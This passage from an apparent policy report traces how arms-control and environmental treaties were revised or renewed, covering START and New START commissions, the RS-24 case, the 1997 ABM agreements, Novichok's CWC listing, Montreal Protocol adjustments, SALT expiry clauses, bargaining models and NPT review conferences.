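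The commission used its powers often, and by December 2000 its agreements were numbered up to 44. Even an agreement on procedure could touch on a disagreement about what the treaty required. Agreement 44 let a party eliminate its mobile missiles in phases. When it took effect, Washington attached a reservation, maintaining in its *Unilateral Statement by the United States* (2000) that the elimination rules covered only the first stage of its own Peacekeeper missile.

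New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission concluded eight agreements from 2012 to 2017, none of which changed a limit on weapons. *Agreement Number 1* (2012) dealt with demonstrations of equipment for playing back telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Under another, American crews measured the position of a cover on Trident missiles during inspections, with a tolerance of three centimetres. Only three of the eight relied on Article XV(2). These three moved the date of an annual discussion, revised a list of radiation detectors, and shifted two reporting periods so that one ended on 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits became binding.

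### The RS-24 and the red box

START's commission handled a far more consequential decision as a question about paint and canisters. In the 2000s Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were ageing, and the only land-based missile it was producing to replace them was the single-warhead Topol-M, so Russia's warhead numbers were about to fall steeply. Russia responded by declaring a Topol-M with several warheads a new type, the RS-24. But START required a new type to have "functionally-related observable differences" from the old one (quoted in Podvig and Woolf), and the RS-24 had none.

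The commission dealt with the missile in December 2007. The two statements in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) cover less than the case's reputation suggests. One concerned a single test launcher, which Russia was converting from Topol-M use by replacing cabling and boxes of launch equipment. Russia promised to mark the launcher with paint, declare it to inspectors and supply a photograph, and the United States agreed that this settled how to count it.

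The other statement concerned the factory at Votkinsk, where the United States monitored departing missiles. Canisters for the RS-24 prototype would have a removable red section at the front and a four-digit number on the left side. The United States considered its existing checks sufficient to recognise these canisters.

Neither statement declared that the RS-24 met START's definition of a new type. But once the missile had its own name, its own entry in the treaty data and a visible mark, both sides could treat it as a new type. Russia flew it again twenty days later.

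Podvig and Woolf think the United States made a political decision not to pursue the matter, and the commission then found a way to formalize it. The commission's own rules did not allow it to grant Russia hundreds of extra warheads, but the outcome came close to that. New START later listed the RS-24 as an existing type, separate from the Topol-M, and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, so the old question no longer mattered legally.

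### The 1997 line between theatre and strategic defences

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles but left defences against shorter-range ones, known as theatre defences, largely unrestricted. It also forbade giving other systems the ability to stop long-range missiles, but it set no speed or range at which a theatre defence would have that ability. The 1978 statement on testing "in an ABM mode" had answered part of the question of where that threshold lay, without ratification. In the 1990s, when the United States was developing much faster interceptors, the two governments returned to the question in the same commission.

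In NTI's account, Russia proposed in January 1994 to limit theatre interceptors to 3 kilometres per second. The United States refused, because the limit would have ruled out systems its navy and air force were planning. By June 1996 the commission had reached an initial agreement on the slower interceptors, but Russia would not sign it without rules for the faster ones, and the United States cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 31 October. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main elements at a summit in March 1997. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements on 26 September.

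The parties allowed interceptors of up to 3 kilometres per second as long as nobody tested them against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. A warhead from an intercontinental missile arrives at roughly 7 kilometres per second, so a system tested within these limits would not have been shown to work against one. For faster interceptors, the parties kept the same target limits and banned space-based interceptors, but set no limit on interceptor speed. They also promised to notify each other of tests and exchange plans every year. A separate memorandum made the four former Soviet states joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty, with one defence site between them.

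These agreements needed ratification. A 1994 US law required any agreement that substantively modified the ABM Treaty to go through the treaty process, and by 1997 the Senate's Republican majority wanted a national missile defence that the treaty prohibited. The Clinton administration never submitted the agreements to the Senate. In March 1999 senators voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national missile defence as soon as technology allowed. Russia's parliament approved the agreements in 2000, but the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the agreements never took effect.

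The 1978 and 1997 texts both defined what counted as a strategic defence. The 1997 text also changed the list of parties, which made it harder to present as a clarification. The larger difference was probably that in 1978 few people in Washington wanted to build the systems the treaty restricted.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention lists a new poison

In a commission with two members, each side can still veto changes made through a simplified procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention removes that veto for part of the treaty. An ordinary amendment requires a special conference, a majority of all the parties with none voting against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. But Article XV provides a shorter route for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and every change to the Annex on Chemicals takes it. A few parts of the annexes cannot be changed this way,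 including the detailed rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice.

The annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those that pose the greatest military danger and have the least peaceful use. States must declare the facilities where they make these chemicals and admit inspectors, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total.

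On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a Russian former double agent, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent, one of a group developed by the Soviet Union. In June, a second exposure, in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman. Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), identified the poison. It was not on any of the convention's schedules, or lists of chemicals. Using it was already illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) explains that some of the convention's working arrangements apply only to listed chemicals.

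The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed five. Both lists included the Salisbury poison. Two conference decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), record most of the steps:

| Step and deadline | U.S., Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
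|---|---|---|
| A party submits the text to the Director-General | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it within 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days | In favour, 14 January 2019 | Not adopted, 25 February 2019 |
| Any party may object within the next 90 days; otherwise the recommendation stands | Russia objected, 9 April | Burundi objected, 9 April |
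| After an objection, the conference of all parties decides at its next session | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Modified version adopted, 27 November 2019 |
| The change binds every party 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

Without an objection, the process takes about a year at most. In this case it took almost twenty months, and states spent the time bargaining. Many delegations doubted that Russia's fifth family met the criteria for Schedule 1. The four governments consulted with OPCW officials over the summer, and Russia submitted a modified list in September. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), Fernando Arias confirmed that no state had to deposit a new ratification. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) set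 the date when the new list took effect.

Russia's objection could delay the listing but not prevent it. If consensus fails, the conference can decide such matters by a two-thirds majority. At a special session in June 2018, a majority had outvoted Russia and others to let the OPCW name the users of chemical weapons. Russia probably expected to lose another vote. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its own proposal.

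The listing counts as modest deepening. It placed new duties on every party, they took effect, and Russia could have blocked them with one vote under the ordinary amendment rule. But the annex had gone unchanged for more than twenty years, and the parties used the procedure only after an attack with an unlisted poison.

### Why the ozone treaty tightened so fast

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest comparison from outside arms control. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Its negotiators made the size and timing of the cuts in these chemicals adjustable.

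Under Article 2(9), the parties may tighten the schedule for any chemical the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting. The parties try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Before a 1990 amendment, the two thirds instead had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, even those that voted against it. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

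Article 6 ties these decisions to expert advice. The parties must review the controls at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. There are now three panels, covering ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Many members of the technology panel come from the industries that used the chemicals, so they know which uses have a working substitute. In 1989 the first technical assessment found that countries could end nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000, and the parties adopted that date a year later.

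The schedule for industrial countries, measured against 1986 levels, changed as follows:

| | Original protocol, 1987 | London adjustment, 1990 | Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 20% cut by 1993, 50% by 1998 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, phase-out by 2000 | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze from 1992 | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |

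In the Montreal Protocol, countries promised to halve CFCs by 1998. Within about five years of signing, they had agreed to end them by 1996, with small exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment and ratification, which took longer than adjustment after the London meeting. The meeting's adjustments took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, while the amendment it adopted at the same time, covering carbon tetrachloride and several other chemicals, entered into force in August 1992 and bound only the states that had ratified it. The two methods work well in sequence. A 1992 amendment placed hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less damaging substitute for CFCs, under the treaty's controls, and a 2007 adjustment moved the developing countries' main phase-out date for them from 2040 to 2030.

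Some of these cuts would have happened anyway. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the European Community decided in 1989 to end them by the end of the century. President George H. W. Bush set an American deadline of the end of 1995 nine months before the Copenhagen meeting. But the adjustments bound the slower countries to the same dates and assured companies investing in substitutes that their competitors would face the same rules.

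The arms commissions had no comparable power. Their charters barred them from changing the kind of numbers that the ozone parties could adjust, and each member had a veto. They also had no neutral panel to establish what was feasible, and each side relied on its own intelligence agencies and weapons experts.

But a better clause would not have been enough. As substitutes improved, giving up CFCs became cheaper and governments had less to gain from cheating, so in the terms of Downs and colleagues, deeper cuts needed less punishment to sustain them. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states outside it, and from 1991 a fund paid the extra costs of developing countries. A government that gives up missiles gets no such help, and the fewer it keeps, the more a rival gains by hiding some. It is hard to imagine Washington or Moscow letting other states vote on its warhead ceiling,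 and the same reluctance may limit who can update thresholds in an AI agreement.

### The objection from legislatures

Simplified change lets officials alter a country's obligations without asking its legislature. American conservatives raised this concern during the debate on New START. In *“New START” and Missile Defense*, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, pointed out that the treaty's commission could rewrite parts of the Protocol, including the verification rules, without the Senate's consent (Ford 2010). The Protocol also defined the commission's powers, so the commission might even widen them. Ford reported the fear that the Obama administration would use talks in the commission to concede limits on missile defence. Stephen Hadley, formerly President George W. Bush's national security adviser, called the commission's power to make changes "troubling" and wanted the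 Senate to forbid its use.

The clause barred substantive changes, but the RS-24 case gives the objection some weight. In that case, the two executive branches handled a militarily important matter as a procedural one, and neither legislature voted on it.

Ford conceded that the history of such commissions pointed more to deadlock than to collusion, and New START's eight agreements support his view. A legislature also consents to the delegation when it approves the treaty, and it can attach conditions. In December 2010 the Senate did not follow Hadley's advice, but it required the president to consult the leaders of its Foreign Relations Committee before the commission considered additional measures.

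Legislatures can also control how such changes take effect in domestic law. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out if the Montreal Protocol's parties tightened theirs. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision by those parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was not law that American courts could enforce. It warned that any other reading would raise constitutional doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. The ruling protects Congress's power to make law, but it means that a country can have international obligations that its own courts will not enforce.

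Defenders of simplified change can cite the 1997 missile defence agreements, which took almost four years to negotiate and never received a Senate vote. Senators who wanted to end the ABM Treaty saw that outcome as a good reason to require one.

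## Expiry dates and promises to negotiate again

Treaty commissions revised procedures, but governments made the large changes through new negotiations. Many arms agreements contain a clause meant to prompt those negotiations. A fixed term ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties act first. A duty to negotiate requires them to seek another agreement. A right to reopen lets a party ask for new terms when a specified event occurs, such as the invention of a new kind of weapon. If nobody acts, the existing limits end under a fixed term but stay in place under the other two clauses.

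### What the clauses of 1968 and 1972 promised

| Clause | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI (1968) | Negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | No deadline and no disarmament treaty |
| NPT, Article X(2) (1968) | After 25 years, a conference decides how long the treaty continues | Made permanent in 1995 |
| Interim Agreement, Article VIII (1972) | Five-year term unless a fuller agreement replaces it | Expired in October 1977 without a successor |
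| ABM Treaty, Article XI, and Interim Agreement, Article VII (1972) | Continue "active negotiations" on offensive arms | SALT II, signed in 1979, never in force |
| U.S. statement of 9 May 1972 | No fuller agreement within five years would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty | No such agreement by 1977; the United States stayed until 2002 |
| ABM Treaty, Agreed Statement D (1972) | Discuss limits if defences based on new physical principles appear | No new limits; a dispute about the clause from 1985 |

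The *Interim Agreement* (1972) also provided that its limits would not prejudice the terms of a later treaty. This mattered because the limits were unequal. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States 710 on 44.

The promise of further talks let both delegations postpone demands they could not win in 1972. The Americans withdrew a proposal to ban mobile land-based missiles and deferred the subject to the next round. The Soviets said the next round would have to deal with American submarine bases abroad. They also claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, but the United States rejected that claim twice.

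Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, tried to strengthen the duty to negotiate. In a statement of 9 May, printed in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), he warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardise American "supreme interests", the treaty's test for lawful withdrawal. The five years ran out, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Leaving would have made little sense, since the United States had already deactivated its only missile defence site and withdrawal would have freed the Soviet Union to expand its own.

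In Statement D, the negotiators promised to discuss specific limits on whatever might one day replace interceptors and radars, because they could not foresee what that would be. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers and similar weapons for its Strategic Defense Initiative, cited the statement as evidence that the treaty did not prohibit developing and testing them. A clause intended to keep the treaty up to date thus supplied the main argument that it did not yet cover the new technology, until the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

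Article VI of the NPT is the most quoted promise of this kind and the hardest to enforce. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced its wording in 1967, called it an "imperfect obligation", according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also conclude such negotiations, but like Article VI it set no deadline. The preambles of both the Interim Agreement and New START mention Article VI, which is weak evidence that it led to them. The wording has not changed since 1968, but the deep American and Soviet cuts began only when relations improved in the late 1980s.

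### From the Interim Agreement to SALT II

In the *Vladivostok Agreement*, their joint statement of November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev planned a treaty that would take over from the Interim Agreement when it ended in October 1977 and run to the end of 1985. They thought the prospects of finishing it in 1975 were good. They had also agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

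The negotiations lasted until 1979. The two sides disagreed about American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber, and in March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes the proposal's failure to its departure from the Vladivostok terms.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then suggested dividing the deal into parts that would cover different periods. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks lists three: an interim agreement for two years, a treaty until 1985, and a statement of principles for a third round of SALT. The final package kept roughly this structure, with a protocol due to expire at the end of 1981 covering the most disputed weapons, including mobile missiles, an issue left unresolved in 1972.

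By August 1977 it was clear that the treaty would not be ready by October. On 18 August, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House*, Vance and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed that the two governments needed to extend the Interim Agreement and should do it informally. Congress had approved the original, so a formal extension would probably have required another vote. In September each government announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the other showed the same restraint. Both sides kept to the agreement's limits after it expired on 3 October.

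The parallel statements preserved the freeze, but they also removed most of the consequences of missing the deadline. The talks went on for another twenty months. Negotiators still made some concessions in order to finish. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Gromyko agreeing to count every launcher in two disputed Soviet missile areas as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles. He maintained that American satellites could distinguish these launchers from the others, but said he was yielding so that the treaty could be completed soon.

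Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty would not have changed much. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the Soviet Union would have to give up about 300 launchers and bombers, while the United States, with about 2,150, could add some. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place.

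Both governments nonetheless said they would respect the treaty. Reagan, who had campaigned against it, promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. Reagan announced in May 1986 that its limits would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber carrying cruise missiles. By then the two sides had largely observed expired or unratified limits for nine years, almost twice the formal term of the Interim Agreement.

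### START's expiry and New START

START had a fifteen-year term that ended on 5 December 2009. It allowed repeated five-year extensions, and the parties had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider one. Neither wanted it to continue unchanged. Russia found the treaty's inspections burdensome, especially the permanent American monitoring at Votkinsk, and the George W. Bush administration preferred a much looser arrangement.

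Serious negotiations began only in 2009, under Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev. In April they set a goal of finishing by December. By July they had narrowed the warhead ceiling to between 1,500 and 1,675, but for missiles and bombers they could agree only on a range of 500 to 1,100. When the deadline arrived without a treaty, they promised to keep working together in the spirit of START. They signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011.

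A political statement could preserve less of an expired treaty in 2009 than in 1977. The Interim Agreement relied on satellites, which kept flying after it expired, but START relied on inspectors, whose legal rights and immunities on foreign soil ended with the treaty. Inspections therefore stopped for more than a year. A 2002 treaty still required each side to cut its warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it had no inspections of its own. In the Senate debate on New START, supporters cited the gap in inspections as a reason to approve the treaty quickly.

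START's expiry date explains the timing of New START better than its content. Without that date, the two governments might well have left START alone for years. But both presidents also wanted better relations, and Russia, whose missiles were ageing, had its own reasons to want American forces limited. The new treaty set a lower warhead ceiling, though under different counting rules, and it did not restore the monitoring at Votkinsk. New START is the best evidence in arms control that an expiry date can deepen an agreement, but the date probably did no more than speed up a bargain that both sides wanted.

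### Why states choose short terms

According to Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 percent of economic agreements in a random sample had an end date, as did just over half of environmental ones. She argues that states limit the term because they often can't tell in advance who will gain from an agreement.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models an agreement whose value the parties learn only by using it. In the simplest version, two states choose between one agreement lasting two periods and two agreements lasting one period each. With the shorter agreements, they see how the gains were divided in the first period and can then renegotiate the division. Renegotiating is a burden, but so is breaking an agreement that has turned out badly, and states that dislike risk will accept some burden to avoid being stuck with poor terms.

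A short agreement becomes more attractive as the division of gains becomes more uncertain. What Koremenos calls noise makes it less attractive. If outside events affect the results as much as the agreement does, the states learn little from the first period, and renegotiation may not be worth the effort. In a fuller version of the model, the states can follow a trial agreement with a permanent one.

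*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) extended the argument to shocks that continue after signature and found support for it in a random sample of agreements. Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporter a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. According to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), a limited term made the quotas tolerable to both groups. Later agreements changed the quotas three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks these short agreements demanded more of their members than some permanent human rights treaties do.

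Uncertainty is only part of the explanation. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed her data and found that time limits were also more common between states that already had agreements with each other, and that these earlier agreements changed the effect of uncertainty. That seems plausible for Washington and Moscow, which could expect to negotiate again whatever happened to one treaty.

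The negotiations on the NPT fit Koremenos's account fairly well. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* shows that the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a treaty without an end date, and that American officials hoped a review conference would satisfy the doubters, but it did not. A West German official feared that the treaty would prevent his country's industry from keeping up with modern technology. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a renewable term with an easy exit at the end of each period, but the Soviet Union refused the exit.

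The compromise was twenty-five years, roughly the age of nuclear technology at the time. West Germany would have preferred five to ten years. Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for so long without knowing what the future would bring, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

By 1995 the European allies had dropped their opposition to a permanent treaty. Experience with the treaty was part of the reason, but Onderco also credits American military aid and security guarantees and a growing distaste for nuclear weapons. Koremenos's model treats a short term as insurance against bad luck, but many non-aligned states had come to value the end date as a way to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

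### Why long terms can delay agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, identifies a further advantage of short horizons, which is that they give states less reason to hold out for better terms. States first have to bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a state that cheats has more to lose. But bargaining is harder, because better terms are worth more and each side has more reason to hold out for them.

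In Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. State 1 gets *x* a year from the agreement it prefers and *y* from the other, and state 2 gets 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. Until one of them gives in, they pay yearly costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ for having no agreement. They discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*, so outlasting the other side is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*. Neither knows when the other will concede. In equilibrium each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer, and if they do not agree at once, the expected wait is

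(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Fearon's example uses *x* = 1, *y* = 0, costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10 percent. The expected wait is then one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 percent. If the discount rate falls to 5 percent, the expected wait doubles. Fearon finds the same pattern when the gains from cooperation will end on a known date, because states have less reason to hold out the sooner those gains end.

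An expiry date does not quite reproduce that condition. If the parties expect the first terms to become the starting point for every renewal, they may fight over a five-year agreement as hard as over a permanent one. To try to prevent this, negotiators included a clause in the Interim Agreement that its limits would not prejudice later terms. The model also allows only two possible agreements. When states can offer compromises in between, bargaining theory has no clear result, and some models predict immediate agreement.

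Fearon's evidence from arms control is suggestive. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made a case for holding out, arguing that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. By the time of SALT I, satellites had largely solved verification, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and at what levels. Fearon uses this history to dispute the claim by Downs and colleagues that weak enforcement explains shallow agreements. He argues that they never show American and Soviet leaders giving up valuable deeper agreements for that reason. But he concedes that poor monitoring may have prevented serious bargaining before satellites existed.

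### A worked example of treaty length

The trade-off between outdated terms and repeated bargaining can be put in a simple formula. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an agreement fits its circumstances perfectly on the day it begins, and the yearly cost of the misfit then grows by *a* each year. Over a term of *T* years, this cost averages *aT*/2 a year. Each renegotiation costs *k*, or *k*/*T* when spread over the term. The average yearly loss is therefore

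*aT*/2 + *k*/*T*,

which is least when *T* = √(2*k*/*a*).

With *k* = 8 and *a* = 1, the best term is four years. With *a* = 16, as might happen with a fast-changing technology, it is one year, and keeping the four-year term would raise the average loss from 16 to 34. Because of the square root, circumstances have to change four times as fast to halve the best term.

The formula assumes every renegotiation succeeds. Suppose instead that one in four fails, and that each failure adds a cost of 40. The expected cost of a renegotiation then rises from 8 to 18, and with *a* = 1 the best term rises from four years to six. Rivals who doubt they could agree again should therefore choose a longer term than they would if they considered only the pace of change.

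### Whether deadlines force progress

Trade negotiations offer some evidence that deadlines help, though Fearon reports that those the negotiators declared themselves were mostly useless. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. The administration had not asked for an extension, which convinced the other governments that they would gain nothing by waiting. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even deadlines of this kind pass while they argued about farm subsidies.

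The American and Soviet, later Russian, agreements on long-range offensive weapons are a harsher test. Five of them had fixed terms: the Interim Agreement, SALT II, START, the 2002 treaty and New START. Only the 2002 treaty had a successor in force by its expiry date. START's successor took effect after START had expired. SALT II followed the Interim Agreement but never became binding, and it expired without a successor. The parties extended New START once, in 2021, and it also expired without a successor, in February 2026.

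A deadline seems to help when both governments already want an agreement and neither can postpone the date without much harm. Postponement did almost no harm in 1977, but in 2009 the loss of inspections gave both sides a reason to hurry. That loss also does the most damage if the talks fail, so an expiry date that puts real pressure on the parties also puts more of the existing agreement at risk.

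A duty to negotiate avoids that risk but is easy to postpone. In 1997 the United States and Russia planned a third START treaty with lower ceilings, but put off negotiating it until START II, signed in 1993, took effect. In documents from that September, collected by the Acronym Institute, they extended START II's deadline for reductions by several years, and the United States said it hoped Russian ratification would allow them to complete START III quickly. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, with conditions that the United States never met. START II never took effect, and the two governments never concluded START III.

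## Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VI of the NPT set no deadline for disarmament, but Article VIII(3) gave the parties a way to review progress regularly. Article VIII(3) called for a conference five years after the treaty took effect to check whether the parties were achieving the treaty's purposes, and it let a majority of them request another every five years. The parties have held eleven review conferences, the latest in 2026.

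### How a conference works

A preparatory committee of all the parties meets for two weeks in each of the three years before each review conference. According to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, the committee's papers and summaries are not binding and serve only as material for the conference.

The conference usually lasts four weeks, and three main committees divide the treaty's subjects among them. One covers disarmament and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, another covers inspections and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the third covers peaceful nuclear energy. The committee chairs then usually draft reports, which the conference president combines into a final document, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute.

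Review conferences can decide matters of substance without consensus, though consensus is strongly preferred. Under the draft rules for 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026), delegates must exhaust every effort at agreement before voting on a matter of substance. If a vote still looks necessary, the president must postpone it for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, two thirds of those voting can decide the matter, as long as they include a majority of the states taking part.

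No conference has adopted a final document by vote. The documents are politically important but not legally binding, as Inside Justice's *NPT RevCon 2005 Ends Without Consensus* (2005) points out, so a majority that outvoted the nuclear powers on disarmament still could not make them disarm. Delegations therefore act as if consensus were required, which gives each of them a veto in practice.

The parties have more freedom over the form of a review conference's outcome. *The False Binary* (2026), by the London research group BASIC, argues that the treaty does not require a single comprehensive document and that the parties have come to treat one as the only way a conference can succeed.

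| Conference | Outcome | Issue that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, with reservations attached | Pace of disarmament |
| 1980 | No agreement | Disarmament, above all a test ban |
| 1985 | Final document that recorded a disagreement | Test ban |
| 1990 | No agreement | Test ban |
| 1995 | Treaty made permanent, with a package of other decisions | Extension of the treaty |
| 2000 | Full final document, with thirteen disarmament steps | Commitment to eliminate nuclear arsenals |
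| 2005 | No agreement | Standing of the promises made in 2000 |
| 2010 | Action plan of 64 points | Disarmament steps and a conference on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No agreement | Date of the Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No agreement | Wording on Iran |

Even the conferences that reached consensus varied in how fully the parties agreed. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that only the 2000 conference agreed without caveats on both a review of the past five years and a plan for the next five. In 1975 the conference president wrote most of the declaration, and delegations accepted it after adding their own interpretations to the record. In 1985 the parties kept formal consensus by stating openly that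 they disagreed about a test ban, an outcome one scholar called a "bogus consensus".

### The bargain of 1995

Article X(2) required the parties to decide at the 1995 conference whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could decide this for all of them, with no new ratification.

The nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent and could probably have won a vote, because more than a hundred states, a majority, had sponsored a Canadian resolution in favour. But a divided vote would have left a large and resentful minority inside a treaty that any member could leave on three months' notice. As UNIDIR explains, the nuclear powers' strong interest in permanence gave the other states, especially the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, significant bargaining power.

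In return for agreeing to make the treaty permanent, the non-nuclear states obtained a set of principles and objectives, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. The principles included a promise to complete a test ban by 1996 and to negotiate an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The new review process required preparatory meetings to discuss substance as well as arrangements, and review conferences to consider future steps as well as past performance. The resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It mattered most to the Arab states, whose main concern was Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

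The conference adopted the whole package without a vote, but it could not agree on a review of the previous five years.

The permanent extension took effect at once and bound every party, while most of what the non-nuclear states received in return was a political promise. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on fissile material for weapons and no zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. A clause in the treaty had forced the parties to decide on extension. The result counts as deepening, since states that had given up nuclear weapons for twenty-five years now gave them up permanently, but it added no obligations for the nuclear powers.

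### Thirteen steps and sixty-four actions

At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This undertaking was one of thirteen practical steps, which also covered the test ban's entry into force and the principle of irreversible disarmament. Johnson (2000), in *The 2000 NPT Review Conference*, quotes the conference president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, calling the outcome "delicate" and "hard-won". Some observers thought the delegations had only hidden their differences behind ambiguous wording, and UNIDIR notes that the prospects for carrying out the steps already looked bleak.

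One of the thirteen steps was for the United States and Russia to bring START II into force, conclude START III and preserve the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and neither START II nor START III took effect. By 2004 the parties could not agree whether the next conference should use the 2000 document as its framework (Johnson 2004, *Report on the 2004 NPT PrepCom*). At the 2005 conference, several nuclear powers disavowed the thirteen steps.

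The mood had improved by 2010. The conference followed achievements in arms control between Washington and Moscow (Potter, Lewis and colleagues, 2010, *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*). Agreement was still uncertain on the last day. According to Acheson (2010), in *Thinking beyond the NPT Review Process*, the Iranian delegation spent a tense morning waiting for instructions from Tehran before the conference adopted the text without objection. The parties agreed on an action plan that reaffirmed the thirteen steps and endorsed a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone. They did not agree on the review of past conduct, which went into the document as the president's own reflection.

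Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015), in *The NPT Action Plan*, scored all 64 actions for Reaching Critical Will, using public sources up to February 2015:

| Subject | Actions | Definite progress | Limited progress | No concrete progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 64 | 28 | 21 | 15 |

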